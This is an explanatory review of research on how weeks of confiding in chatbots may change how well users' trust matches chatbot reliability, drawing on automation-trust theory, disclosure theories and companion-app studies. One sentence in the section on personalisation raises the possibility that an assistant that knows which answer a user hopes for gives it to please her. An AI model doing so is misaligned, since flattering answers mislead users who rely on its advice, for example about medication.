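# How weeks of self-disclosure to a chatbot affect users' trust calibration

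## What trust calibration and self-disclosure mean

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches how well the system performs. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers, whose operators have to decide when to leave the machine alone and when to step in. It now applies to private life too. Many people tell chatbots about their feelings, families and health, which psychologists call self-disclosure. Some then ask the same chatbot for advice that could hurt them if it were wrong.

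Suppose a woman starts using a general-purpose chatbot for recipes, and the recipes work. One evening she mentions that she is cooking for one because she and her husband have quarrelled, and for the next month she writes to the chatbot about the marriage most nights. The replies are patient and kind. Then her doctor prescribes a new tablet, and she asks the chatbot whether she can take it with the one she already takes. She believes the answer. The recipes gave her some evidence of the chatbot's grasp of cooking, and the month of conversation gave her evidence of its manner, but neither is much evidence of what it knows about drug interactions. If she trusts the answer about the tablet more than she would have on the first day, she may have learned something true about the chatbot by confiding in it, or confiding may have led her to trust it more than she should, and her confidence would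 feel the same to her in both cases.

### Confiding in a chatbot

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. It varies in breadth (how many topics) and depth (how intimate). Someone who chats about her job, her diet and her holiday plans discloses broadly but not deeply. By the end of her month, the woman with the quarrel has disclosed very deeply on one subject. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of robots that talk about themselves, summarises social penetration theory as the view that disclosure between people starts with superficial information and deepens as the relationship goes on.

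A user who confides in a chatbot for long enough may come to feel a bond with it. Researchers call a relationship parasocial when the other party does not return the bond as a person would. They first described such relationships between audiences and media figures, and the term fits chatbots a little awkwardly because, unlike a television presenter, a chatbot replies.

Users commonly move from asking a chatbot about recipes to talking about their marriage. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who use general-purpose assistants for practical tasks often end up getting emotional support from them without having looked for a companion. UK survey results are consistent with this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in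 a month-long trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use involved general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which 68% had used, compared with 5% for AI designed for companionship.

American estimates are lower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that one in ten of 5,119 US adults used chatbots for emotional support. The share is one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Much of the gap between these estimates and the British third comes from how the question was worded and who was counted. The British question also included companionship and social interaction. And only about half of US adults use chatbots, so a tenth of adults is roughly a fifth of users, close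 to the 25% of users that *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites from another national survey. Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller figure. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude are "affective", a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites alongside the surveys. Someone who confides in a chatbot twice a month and asks it for computer code every day would be counted in a survey as using it for emotional support, even though few of their conversations are affective.

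A poll by Elon University in North Carolina used the broadest definition of companion use. It classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The group's answers are more useful than its size. Half said they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, and 67% had used it for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle. Those shares add up to 117%, so at least one in six of the group must have done both.

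### Trust, reliance and reliability

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a decision or sometimes a quality of the thing trusted. Research on automation distinguishes these meanings. The standard account, Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. A user's trust in a chatbot is therefore her expectation that it will serve her well when she could be harmed if it does not. Asking about medication requires this kind of trust, but asking for a joke does not.

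Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, time, effort and self-confidence also affect it. The woman may trust the answer and still ring the pharmacist because calling is easy, while someone else may doubt the answer and take the tablet anyway because the pharmacy has closed. Chat records are poor evidence of either trust or reliance because they show what the user typed next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

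Reliability is how often the assistant does what the user trusts it to do. Researchers have to measure it separately from what users think, because even widespread satisfaction doesn't show that the assistant is reliable.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See describe two ways that trust in automation can go wrong. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which leads people to use the system where they should not. Points below it represent distrust, which leads people to neglect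 a system that would have helped. A patient who ignores a chatbot's correct warning about medication is as badly calibrated as one who believes its false reassurance.

A user's average reliance can match an assistant's reliability even when the user accepts many wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and two users each accept 75. The first user accepts exactly the right ones, while the second accepts answers at random and so ends up with about 56 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and rejects about 19 right ones. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in the system's capability makes only a small difference to how much the person trusts it.

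They add two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The trust of the woman with the tablets has low functional specificity. She came to trust the chatbot through its sympathy and their conversations about dinners, and she applies the same level of trust to what it says about pharmacology.

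A questionnaire that asks people how much they trust AI cannot by itself measure calibration, which also depends on how reliable the AI is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that explain their outputs, argues that users need to recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt to them, and that shifting their average trust does not achieve this. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter condition from the automation literature, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who correctly expects 75% accuracy, but only because the replies are charming, is right by luck. If accuracy then falls while the replies remain charming, she will trust the system as much as before.

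People who are disposed to trust automation are not necessarily worse at noticing when it fails. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is one result from one condition, and it concerns a general disposition, not trust that has grown over a month of self-disclosure. Still, it is a reason not to equate high trust with gullibility.

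*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) casts doubt on whether an account of trust in autopilots fully applies to a confidant. It argues that trust in chatbots is relational, growing more from comfort and a sense of safety than from a record of performance. As a result, this trust is often higher, forms faster and is less calibrated than trust in industrial machinery. This is an argument rather than a measured result. If it is correct, it changes the explanation of where trust comes from but not the definition of calibration, because trust can be compared with reliability whatever produced it.

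### Advice, steadiness and privacy

The comparison requires knowing what the user trusts the assistant for. In personal conversation, trust can involve at least three things. A user may trust the assistant to give correct advice. She may trust it to behave consistently, treating her the same from week to week and not turning cold or strange when she is at her lowest. She may also trust that what she tells it stays private.

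Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust that correspond roughly to these: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates, and how consistently) and purpose (why its designers made it). Privacy is the worst fit, because it depends much more on the company that stores the conversations than on the assistant's own conduct. Similarly, in workplaces, Lee and See note that trust in a supervisor is distinct from trust in the organisation. The first depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, and the second on the support and justice people perceive in the organisation, so a supervisor's kindness is weak evidence that the employer is fair.

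A user's trust in a chatbot can be well calibrated in one area and badly calibrated in another because the feedback differs. She learns that a recipe is bad when she eats the meal. Bad advice about her marriage may take months to show, and she will never see how the other course would have gone. She can observe the chatbot's steadiness every night, but only under the conditions that have come up so far. Thirty calm evenings are little evidence of how it will respond in a crisis, or after the company replaces the underlying model. The conversation gives her no feedback about privacy, because the replies stay the same even if the company sells or leaks her disclosures.

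People do distinguish between these expectations, at least when researchers ask about them one at a time. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, for four weeks. One participant was delighted with its carbonara recipe, but many were reluctant to rely on it for scientific or checkable facts. Nearly all were unsure what data it collected, which led many to limit what they shared.

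Larger surveys show the same split. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) asked the Elon poll's 1,000 companion users separately about trusting AI for information and advice and trusting it to keep their conversations private. For information and advice, 12% trusted AI completely and another 35% quite a lot, compared with 13% and 18% for privacy. Only 2% did not trust the advice at all, while 22% did not trust the privacy at all. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 47% of US adults who use chatbots for health considered the information extremely or very helpful, but only 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information. These results don't show that the advice deserves more trust than the privacy does. People may trust the advice too much, trust the privacy too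 little, or be about right on both.

### How a gap can grow

Finding out whether self-disclosure changes trust calibration requires measuring both the user's trust and the chatbot's reliability over time. In a hypothetical example, a user expects 90% of a chatbot's answers to be right, but 75% are, so her trust exceeds its reliability by 15 percentage points. After confiding in it for a month, she expects 92% to be right. But she now asks about harder, more personal matters, on which the chatbot is right 65% of the time, so the gap has grown to 27 points.

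| | User expects | Answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| After a month | 92% | 65% | 27 points |
| If only her trust had changed | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| If only the reliability had changed | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

The gap is trust minus reliability, so it grew by the change in trust minus the change in reliability, or 2 − (−10) = 12 points. Ten of those points came from the drop in the assistant's reliability. The software itself need not have got worse, because she had started asking it questions it handles less well, and she did not lower her expectations to match. A study that tracked only her trust would have recorded a two-point rise and very likely reported little change.

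It is just as easy to mistake a helpful rise in trust for a harmful one. If a chatbot is right 75% of the time throughout, and a wary user expects 60% at first and 75% after a month, her trust has risen by 15 points and her error is gone. Trust can even fall while calibration gets worse. If the trust of the user in the table had fallen from 90% to 85%, her gap would still have widened from 15 points to 20.

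In Rainie and Husser's tables, from a poll of 1,000 people, 66% of the heaviest AI users trusted its information and advice completely or quite a lot, compared with 11% of the lightest users. Overtrust may grow with use, but heavy users may also have learned which questions the chatbot answers well, or people who trusted it from the start may use it more. The poll didn't measure how many of the answers were right, so it can't show whether users trusted them too much.

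## Why confiding might change trust: theories and their predictions

Psychologists have several explanations for why confiding in someone might make a person trust them more. Most come from research on relationships between people, and most explain liking or closeness rather than belief in what a chatbot says. For confiding to cause overtrust, the user has to go from feeling that the chatbot understands her to believing that it is right. A theory could correctly explain friendship without explaining that change.

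### Closeness

In their 1973 social penetration theory, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor compare a person to an onion, with hobbies in the outer layers and fears and private beliefs near the centre. People reveal more of the inner layers if the exchange is rewarding and has few drawbacks, and the relationship grows closer as they do. According to A First Look, the companion site to a communication textbook, disclosure is rapid at first and slows at the inner layers, and most relationships stall before they reach a stable intimate exchange.

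In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply a later model in which disclosure leads to intimacy when the response makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. They conclude that chatbots can meet this condition for at least some users. In one experiment they describe, people told a secret to either a human or a chatbot, and coders found no difference in how intimate the disclosures were.

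In 1994 Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller published a meta-analysis that separated three effects linking disclosure and liking. People like those who disclose to them, they disclose more to those they already like, and they come to like those they have confided in. A chatbot user does most of the telling, so the third effect is the relevant one, but the meta-analysis included the fewest studies of it. People's tendency to confide in those they already like would produce the same correlation between disclosure and liking, even if confiding did not increase liking.

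Time spent together is another possible cause. *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* reports two experiments supporting the view that people grow more attracted to each other as they become more familiar. To show that disclosure is the cause, researchers need a comparison group that talks to the chatbot for just as long about something impersonal, such as recipes. If that group feels equally close to the chatbot after a month, confiding was not the cause.

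### Inferring trust from one's own behaviour

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people who are unsure of their own attitudes infer them from their behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's. A woman who has written to a chatbot about her marriage for a month may conclude, without quite noticing, that she must trust it because she has confided in it.

Burger (1981), in *Self-disclosure and liking during initial encounters*, tested a similar idea. Participants had a short structured conversation with a partner who was really a tape recording. A week later, Burger told them how intimate their own disclosures had been, and some of this feedback was false. The feedback affected how much they liked the partner, and how much they disclosed in a second conversation, more than their actual disclosure did. The experiment measured liking, not trust in the partner's advice, but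 its design would be easy to adapt to chatbots. Researchers could tell users, at random, that they had disclosed more or less than most people. If this made no difference to their trust, it would count against the self-perception account.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. Someone who has told a chatbot a secret while doubting that it is trustworthy feels uncomfortable about the contradiction, and she can relieve the discomfort by dropping the doubt. Dissonance and self-perception theory differ on what happens if researchers first remind people of their original attitude (Greenwald, 1975). Dissonance theory predicts more change because the reminder sharpens the conflict, while self-perception theory predicts less because people who can recall their attitude don't need to infer it. Greenwald doubted that such experiments could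 decide between the theories. The disagreement still matters for chatbot research because a trust questionnaire on the first day is such a reminder and might alter the change it is meant to measure.

Both theories apply best when the user chose to disclose. If a researcher pays her to discuss her marriage for ten minutes a day, she can attribute her behaviour to the payment and has little reason to infer anything from it. A randomised trial that assigns people to personal conversation could therefore miss this mechanism even if it operates in ordinary use. A user who has told the chatbot a secret might also naturally conclude that the secret is safe, but she has less reason to conclude that the chatbot's information about drug interactions is reliable.

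### From warmth to competence

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) divides trust between colleagues into two forms. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about how reliable a colleague is, and affect-based trust rests on mutual care. A month of talking about a marriage could build the woman's affect-based trust in the chatbot, but the question about the tablets calls for cognition-based trust. She would overtrust the chatbot if her affection for it raised her estimate of its competence.

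In a survey of 194 managers and professionals, McAllister modelled the influence in the opposite direction, from cognition-based to affect-based trust, and found a strong path (standardised coefficient of 0.63). He reasoned that people expect a colleague to be dependable before they invest emotionally in the relationship. He thought the influence could reverse once the bond had matured, and that people would then discount a colleague's transgressions in advance or explain them away, but he did not test this.

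Another of his results is more relevant to calibration. Supervisors' ratings of a colleague's performance correlated at 0.40 with cognition-based trust and at 0.18 with affect-based trust. If those ratings were at all accurate, affect-based trust tracked job performance less closely than cognition-based trust did.

A 2023 review and meta-analysis by Legood and colleagues advises researchers not to use McAllister's definitions or scales for affect-based trust because they do not adequately separate feeling from belief, according to Psych Safety's summary of McAllister's article. A chatbot study that used these scales might appear to show that users' affection had increased their trust in the chatbot's competence, when the scales had only failed to measure the two separately. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording whether users accept wrong answers. If users grow fonder of a chatbot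 over a month but accept no more wrong answers about drug interactions than they did at the start, their fondness has not increased their trust in its competence in a way that could hurt them.

### Social rules for computers

People follow some social rules with computers even when they know they are not dealing with a person. In one experiment, users gave more help to a computer that had previously helped them than to a different computer. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) examined whether people also reciprocate disclosure. The computer gave participants information about itself, such as its technical performance, before asking them about themselves. Both this reciprocity and the order of the questions affected how likely people were to reveal intimate information, and they revealed more when the disclosure deepened gradually. The exchange also made participants rate the computer as more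 attractive and made them more likely to buy a product from it.

Buying something costs money, so this is the closest of Moon's results to reliance. But it doesn't show that people would accept a false statement, since they can buy out of goodwill without believing anything untrue. The computer also called itself "this computer", which kept reminding participants that it had no self to disclose. A chatbot that claims to have had a lonely week might have a stronger effect, or users might find the claim absurd. An experiment could test this by randomly varying what the chatbot discloses. If users confide in and trust a chatbot that never talks about itself as much as one that does, reciprocity does not explain their confiding or their trust.

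### A confidant with no needs

Critics object that theories of human closeness may not apply to chatbots at all. *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness* (Aron and colleagues, 1997), which presents a laboratory procedure for making people feel close, associates close relationships between peers with disclosure that is sustained, escalating and reciprocal. A chatbot has no experiences to disclose in return. Smith and colleagues point out that it also has no tangible needs for the user to meet, and that it did not choose the user, because it gives its full attention to anyone who opens the app. They describe an experiment in which people talked for 20 minutes with a human or with the companion app Replika. The Replika conversations had the most positive tone, yet participants found the humans more likable and responsive.

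Jiang (2024), in *Self-Disclosure to AI*, goes further and calls the gradual growth of trust in an AI confidant misleading, because the AI lacks consciousness and cannot really reciprocate. The essay offers no data. Its objection concerns authenticity, and a chatbot without feelings could still give accurate information.

The objection is most serious for social penetration theory, in which both parties open up and take risks. A user who expects no judgement and owes nothing in return risks less with each disclosure, so she may reach the inner layers quickly without trusting the chatbot much. The objection is also a problem for affect-based trust, which McAllister defined by reciprocated care. It barely affects self-perception theory, because the user needs only her own behaviour to draw the inference. It does not undermine Moon's results either, since her participants knew they were using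 a computer.

Smith and colleagues describe a "dual consciousness" in which people feel connected to a chatbot even though they know it cannot care about them. They also cite a three-week study that varied how much a chatbot disclosed about itself. The chatbot's disclosures encouraged users to disclose more and increased their sense of intimacy. The objection therefore seems weaker as a prediction about what users will feel than as a judgement on whether the relationship is real.

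### Other explanations

Trust may come before disclosure. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, a study of workplace trust, found that people's intention to disclose depended on affect-based trust. High cognition-based trust could not make up for a lack of it, although it mostly could for the intention to rely on someone. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who confides probably already felt some warmth towards the chatbot. The three-stage model proposed in *Human-AI attachment (2026)* starts with a different form of trust. People first expect the AI to be useful, then respond to it emotionally, and only later form a lasting bond. On either view, a survey would find that the users who disclose most also trust the chatbot most, even if confiding had not changed anyone's trust. Repeated measurements would help to show the direction of the effect.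 If early trust predicts later disclosure, but early disclosure does not predict later trust, confiding is probably a result of trust rather than a cause of it.

Loneliness could increase both confiding and trust, because a lonely person has more reason to confide in a chatbot and may also trust it more readily. Smith and colleagues describe a model in which most people first respond to a chatbot as if it were human and then reflect that it is a machine, which weakens the feeling of connection. Lonely users may skip this reflection. If loneliness fully explains the association between confiding and trust, the association should disappear when researchers compare equally lonely people or assign disclosure at random.

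Longer use might also lower trust by exposing errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* cites several experiments in which participants relied more on systems they had seen to be more accurate, or had been told were. But some studies find that people trust computers less than would be rational, known as algorithm aversion, and others find that people trust them too much. The advice in this research usually came in a fixed format, such as a yes-or-no cue. Open-ended conversation gives users more evidence of an adviser's competence, which could improve calibration, but it also exposes them to rhetoric and emotional language, which could worsen it.

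These theories make conflicting predictions that researchers could test. If errors lower trust regardless of the relationship, a mistake that the user notices in the fourth week should reduce trust about as much as the same mistake in the first. If McAllister was right that people in an established bond explain away transgressions, the later mistake should reduce trust less. The test requires mistakes that users can recognize, which is often not possible when the advice is about a marriage.

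Finally, the novelty of the chatbot may wear off. Smith and colleagues describe three studies of new users, lasting from two to twelve weeks, in which conversation or disclosure tended to decline. A decline would interrupt any process that depends on ever deeper disclosure. It would not necessarily reduce trust, because a bored user may ask the chatbot fewer questions but believe its answers as readily as before.

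### From "it understands me" to "it is right"

A user's feeling that the chatbot understands her may be mistaken. *PAIR (2026)* tested a conversational agent that estimates users' emotions as they talk. Participants rated how well it understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but the ratings showed little correspondence with the error in its numerical estimates. Participants never saw those estimates, so they judged by the conversation. They felt understood when the agent clarified their situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. It is sensible to value these things in a listener, but they were a poor guide to how accurately the agent had estimated their emotions.

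Some users do not separate understanding from good advice. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes (2026)* felt understood when a chatbot remembered relevant details or recognised feelings they had not stated. They also treated useful advice as part of empathy, and one described a chatbot's advice as grounded in scientific evidence. They held these views while doubting that the chatbot cared about them, so such doubt evidently does little to keep users from overrating its advice.

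Older experiments show that an impression of warmth can affect other judgements. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating, and neither group was aware that his manner had influenced these judgements. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* tested a judgement closer to competence. Its participants judged a lecturer to be a more effective teacher if the researchers had led them to believe that he was warm. Both experiments concern first impressions, whereas a month of conversation gives users far more evidence about a chatbot, though mostly about its manner.

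*The Decision to Verify (2026)* tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how much people agree with its right and wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, participants agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a less warm one. For correct answers, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. People who trusted chatbots more also agreed more, whether or not the answer was correct. This is the best direct support for the idea that warmth can lead to overtrust. But participants were searching for information and had not spent a month confiding in the chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether being known by a chatbot adds to the effect of its warm manner. Participants also used judgement. Across all the answers, their agreement depended more on whether they thought the question was too difficult for the chatbot than on whether the answer was correct.

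A little evidence suggests that being known by a chatbot adds less to trust than one might expect. In *Tailored to you (2026)*, using a personalised model for a week did not change how comfortable participants felt asking chatbots for advice. A week is short, and feeling comfortable asking for advice is different from accepting wrong answers, but comfort would probably have increased somewhat if feeling known readily made people more confident in the advice.

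### When knowing the user makes advice better

Users are sometimes right to trust an adviser more because it knows them. A doctor who knows what a patient already takes gives safer advice than one who doesn't, and a chatbot may do the same if it has the relevant facts and uses them. It doesn't need to know a user to tell her whether two drugs interact, because the pharmacology is the same for everyone. But whether she can take both may depend on her kidneys, her other medicines and the dose, which the chatbot won't learn from a month of conversation about her husband.

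Suppose 40 of every 100 questions a user asks depend on personal facts. A chatbot gets half of those right without the facts and 80% with them, and it gets 75% of the other 60 right in either case. Disclosing the facts raises its overall accuracy from 65% to 77%, which justifies 12 points more trust on average. But if she started with accurate expectations for both kinds of question and now adds 12 points to each, she expects 62% on the personal questions, which is 18 points too low, and 87% on the others, which is 12 points too high. Her average trust is right, but she relies too heavily on the chatbot for general questions, such as whether two drugs interact.

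The chatbot's information about a user can also be wrong or incomplete. It has only her side of the quarrel, and each further evening adds detail to that side without adding the husband's. It may also fail to retain what she tells it. In forum posts that Smith and colleagues cite, some Replika users complained of having to remind their companions of their names. And an assistant with information about which answer a user hopes for can give her that answer to please her, which raises the separate question of whether warm assistants are less accurate.

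### Predictions over four weeks

The table applies each theory to a user who talks to the same chatbot for four weeks. None of the older theories dealt with wrong advice from a machine, so the last column extends them to cover it.

| Account | Disclosure | Trust | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure creates closeness | Deepens, quickly at first | Rises with closeness | Rises only if closeness affects judgements of competence |
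| Users infer trust from their own behaviour | Rises | Rises most among users with no firm view at the start | Rises if they infer more than that their secrets are safe |
| Warmth spreads to competence | No specific prediction | Rises across unrelated subjects | Rises, even on impersonal questions |
| Users apply social rules | Rises if the chatbot also discloses | Rises if the chatbot also discloses | May rise out of goodwill |
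| Trust comes first | Higher among users who trusted it at the start | Steady | Steady |
| Loneliness causes both | Higher among lonely users | Higher among lonely users, but steady | Higher among lonely users, but steady |
| Errors lower trust | May fall | Falls where users can see the errors | Falls on those subjects |
| Novelty wears off | Falls | Need not change | Need not change |

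## Companion-app users followed over weeks and surveyed

Some of these theories predict that people will tell a chatbot more about themselves over a month, and others that they will tell it less. Researchers who followed users over time have reported both. None of them randomly assigned people to confide or not, so their studies describe how participants' disclosure and trust changed, but not why.

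### Whether disclosure deepens or fades

The evidence that disclosure deepens comes mainly from Replika users. Researchers interviewed 25 of them over 12 weeks and found that relationships with the chatbot formed gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts. Users differed widely in when they began to disclose and what happened afterwards. Relationships grew closer when Replika supported many kinds of interaction and when it met deeper needs, such as social contact or self-reflection. Technical faults and unpredictable events held some relationships back and ended others.

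A second study followed 28 Replika users for the same length of time and surveyed them every two weeks. They talked to the chatbot about everything from emotional problems to daily activities, though the range of subjects could narrow as the relationship matured. The depth of their conversations developed in at least four ways. Users could experience even a chat about their day or a shared fantasy as intimate, so depth is hard to judge from the words alone. In earlier interviews, users of a social chatbot described trust and disclosure rising together, followed by a stable phase in which they might talk less often but still valued the relationship. Message counts alone could therefore make those relationships appear to be fading.

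In a Dutch experiment, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and filled in a questionnaire after each conversation. Their self-disclosure and their attraction to the chatbot fell as the conversations went on.

In a third project, people talked online with the humanoid robot Pepper ten times over five weeks. As time passed, they disclosed more, found its responses more comforting, felt less lonely and rated it as more competent. Among the measures in these older experiments, the competence rating comes closest to trust in a machine's ability. It may have risen because people learned what Pepper could do, or because they had come to like it.

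Part of the disagreement probably comes from who took part. People generally download Replika because they want what it offers, and they can leave if they dislike it. Emmelyn Croes, who set up the Mitsuku experiment, told Tilburg University that most of its participants were students. They were also following the researchers' timetable. But self-selection can't be the whole explanation, because the people who talked to Pepper were also in an experiment, and they disclosed more.

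Mitsuku was also a poor conversationalist by current standards. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analyses 60 randomly chosen conversations from the same experiment. Mitsuku asked more questions than the participants did, and the more it asked, the more they disclosed, but it did not reciprocate. Social chatbots of that period typically followed scripts, repeated themselves and could not refer back to earlier conversations.

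Replika users chose when and how long to talk, while researchers scheduled the conversations with Mitsuku and Pepper. Some participants answered Pepper's questions about life during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave them something personal to discuss. Longer sessions or better questions could lead users to disclose more without making them feel closer to the machine.

Averages may hide differences between users. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a thesis about a chatbot built on GPT-4, notes that laboratory studies of groups contradict studies of individuals in daily life, and it uses 11 case studies instead. If 90 of 100 people each dropped one point on a closeness scale and the other 10 each rose three, the average would fall by 0.6 points even though ten people had become much closer to the chatbot. Those ten may be the most likely to overtrust it.

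Mitsuku and Pepper are now mainly of historical interest, and the Replika of those years was much weaker than its successors. Current chatbots can remember earlier conversations and reply fluently on almost any subject, so the decline among Mitsuku's users is weak evidence about what happens when people confide in a chatbot today.

### Trust over a month

In a four-week study in 2024, Landerberg and colleagues asked 27 users of Snapchat's My AI, who had little previous experience with it, open-ended questions about trust after one week, at the midpoint and at the end. Their trust changed in different directions. Some said that talking to My AI had become more natural and that they now turned to it more readily. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, commercial content or a lack of openness about how it worked. Several said they would stop using it after the study because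 of concerns about trust.

People who treated My AI as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed, while those who treated it as a social chatbot tolerated imprecise answers and rated it more highly. That tolerance is reasonable when users only want company, but not when they ask about their medication.

My AI's friendliness encouraged people to talk, but some found it excessive or false, and one called it "a system to stroke one's ego". Such reactions often reduced trust, which suggests that warmth does not always make a chatbot seem more competent.

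These results provide little evidence about people who confide deeply, because no participant described a strong bond with My AI. The researchers also recruited through their own personal and professional networks. They asked about privacy and risk in all three surveys, which may have made participants warier than ordinary users.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI, then invited some of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. They instructed it to be an AI companion, to listen and respond, and to keep its replies short. It could draw on each participant's earlier sessions. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the fourth.

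Participants rated the new chatbot on the same scales they had used for their own companions. The table shows how many points lower the new chatbot scored on four of the 22 measures. A negative number means it scored higher.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Safety | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Parasocial bond | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
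| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

After one conversation, people rated the new chatbot about as intelligent as their own companion, which many of them had used for more than a month. Hwang and colleagues attribute such early similarity to carry-over, because people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot on every measure. Carry-over matters for calibration because experience with Replika is poor evidence of how well a different system works. Ratings of the new chatbot fell in the second week, perhaps because people were correcting a first impression, and began to recover in the third. By the fourth week, people's ratings of the two chatbots' intelligence no longer differed significantly, although they still felt a weaker bond with the new one and disclosed less deeply to it.

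The ratings may have recovered because people learned what the chatbot was good at or warmed to it through familiarity. The average could also have risen without anyone changing their mind if the most disappointed people were among the 26 who dropped out. Hwang and colleagues also fitted curves to the ratings and projected that most of the narrowing gaps would close after two to four more conversations. This projection deserves little weight because a U-shaped curve keeps rising once it has turned, so the same method would eventually predict that people prefer the plain chatbot to their own companion by an ever larger margin.

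The disclosure figures help with the older disagreement. Mitsuku's users disclosed less over three weeks of scheduled conversations, whereas here the gap in depth shrank from 0.96 to 0.54 points over four weeks. The difference may arise because a better chatbot with a memory draws people out. But all these participants had already chosen to use a companion app, so self-selection could also explain it.

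Hwang and colleagues also tested whether a bond comes before or after disclosure. In their main model, people who see a companion as capable of thinking and acting feel a parasocial bond with it, then engage with it and disclose more, and finally become attached. When the researchers put engagement and disclosure before the bond, about half of the previously significant effects were no longer significant. This counts somewhat against the idea that confiding creates the bond. However, the researchers measured everything in a single survey, so they can't determine which came first.

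The 22 measures did not include trust. Perceived intelligence and perceived safety were the closest, but a user can think a companion is intelligent and still doubt its advice about her marriage. Nobody scored the chatbot's answers, either.

### Trust and disclosure in surveys and chat logs

A personality trait can make someone both more willing to confide and more trusting. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed chat histories from 105 of them. It measured attachment anxiety (fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness). More anxious users trusted ChatGPT's information more (a standardised coefficient of 0.27) and more avoidant users trusted it less (−0.15), controlling for age, gender and frequency of use.

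Users with attachment anxiety were also more likely to find it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, as 39% of all participants did. Like loneliness, attachment anxiety could therefore produce a correlation between confiding and trust even if neither affected the other.

Wang and colleagues measured trust with a single statement about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information for the user's needs. Those needs were mostly academic. In a sample of messages from the most anxious users, 59% asked for technical or homework help and 13% were self-expression, including some very personal disclosures. Students who agreed with the statement may have been thinking of their essays. The researchers conclude that anxious users are more likely to heed ChatGPT's advice, but their questions about behaviour concerned writing style, learning and professional communication, so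 the study doesn't show whether these users would also follow its advice about a relationship or a medicine.

Anxious users did not report significantly more worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of vulnerability, which it would be if anxious users trusted ChatGPT more than its accuracy justified. But the researchers did not check its accuracy. If ChatGPT was usually right about homework, the more trusting students may have been better calibrated than the sceptical ones.

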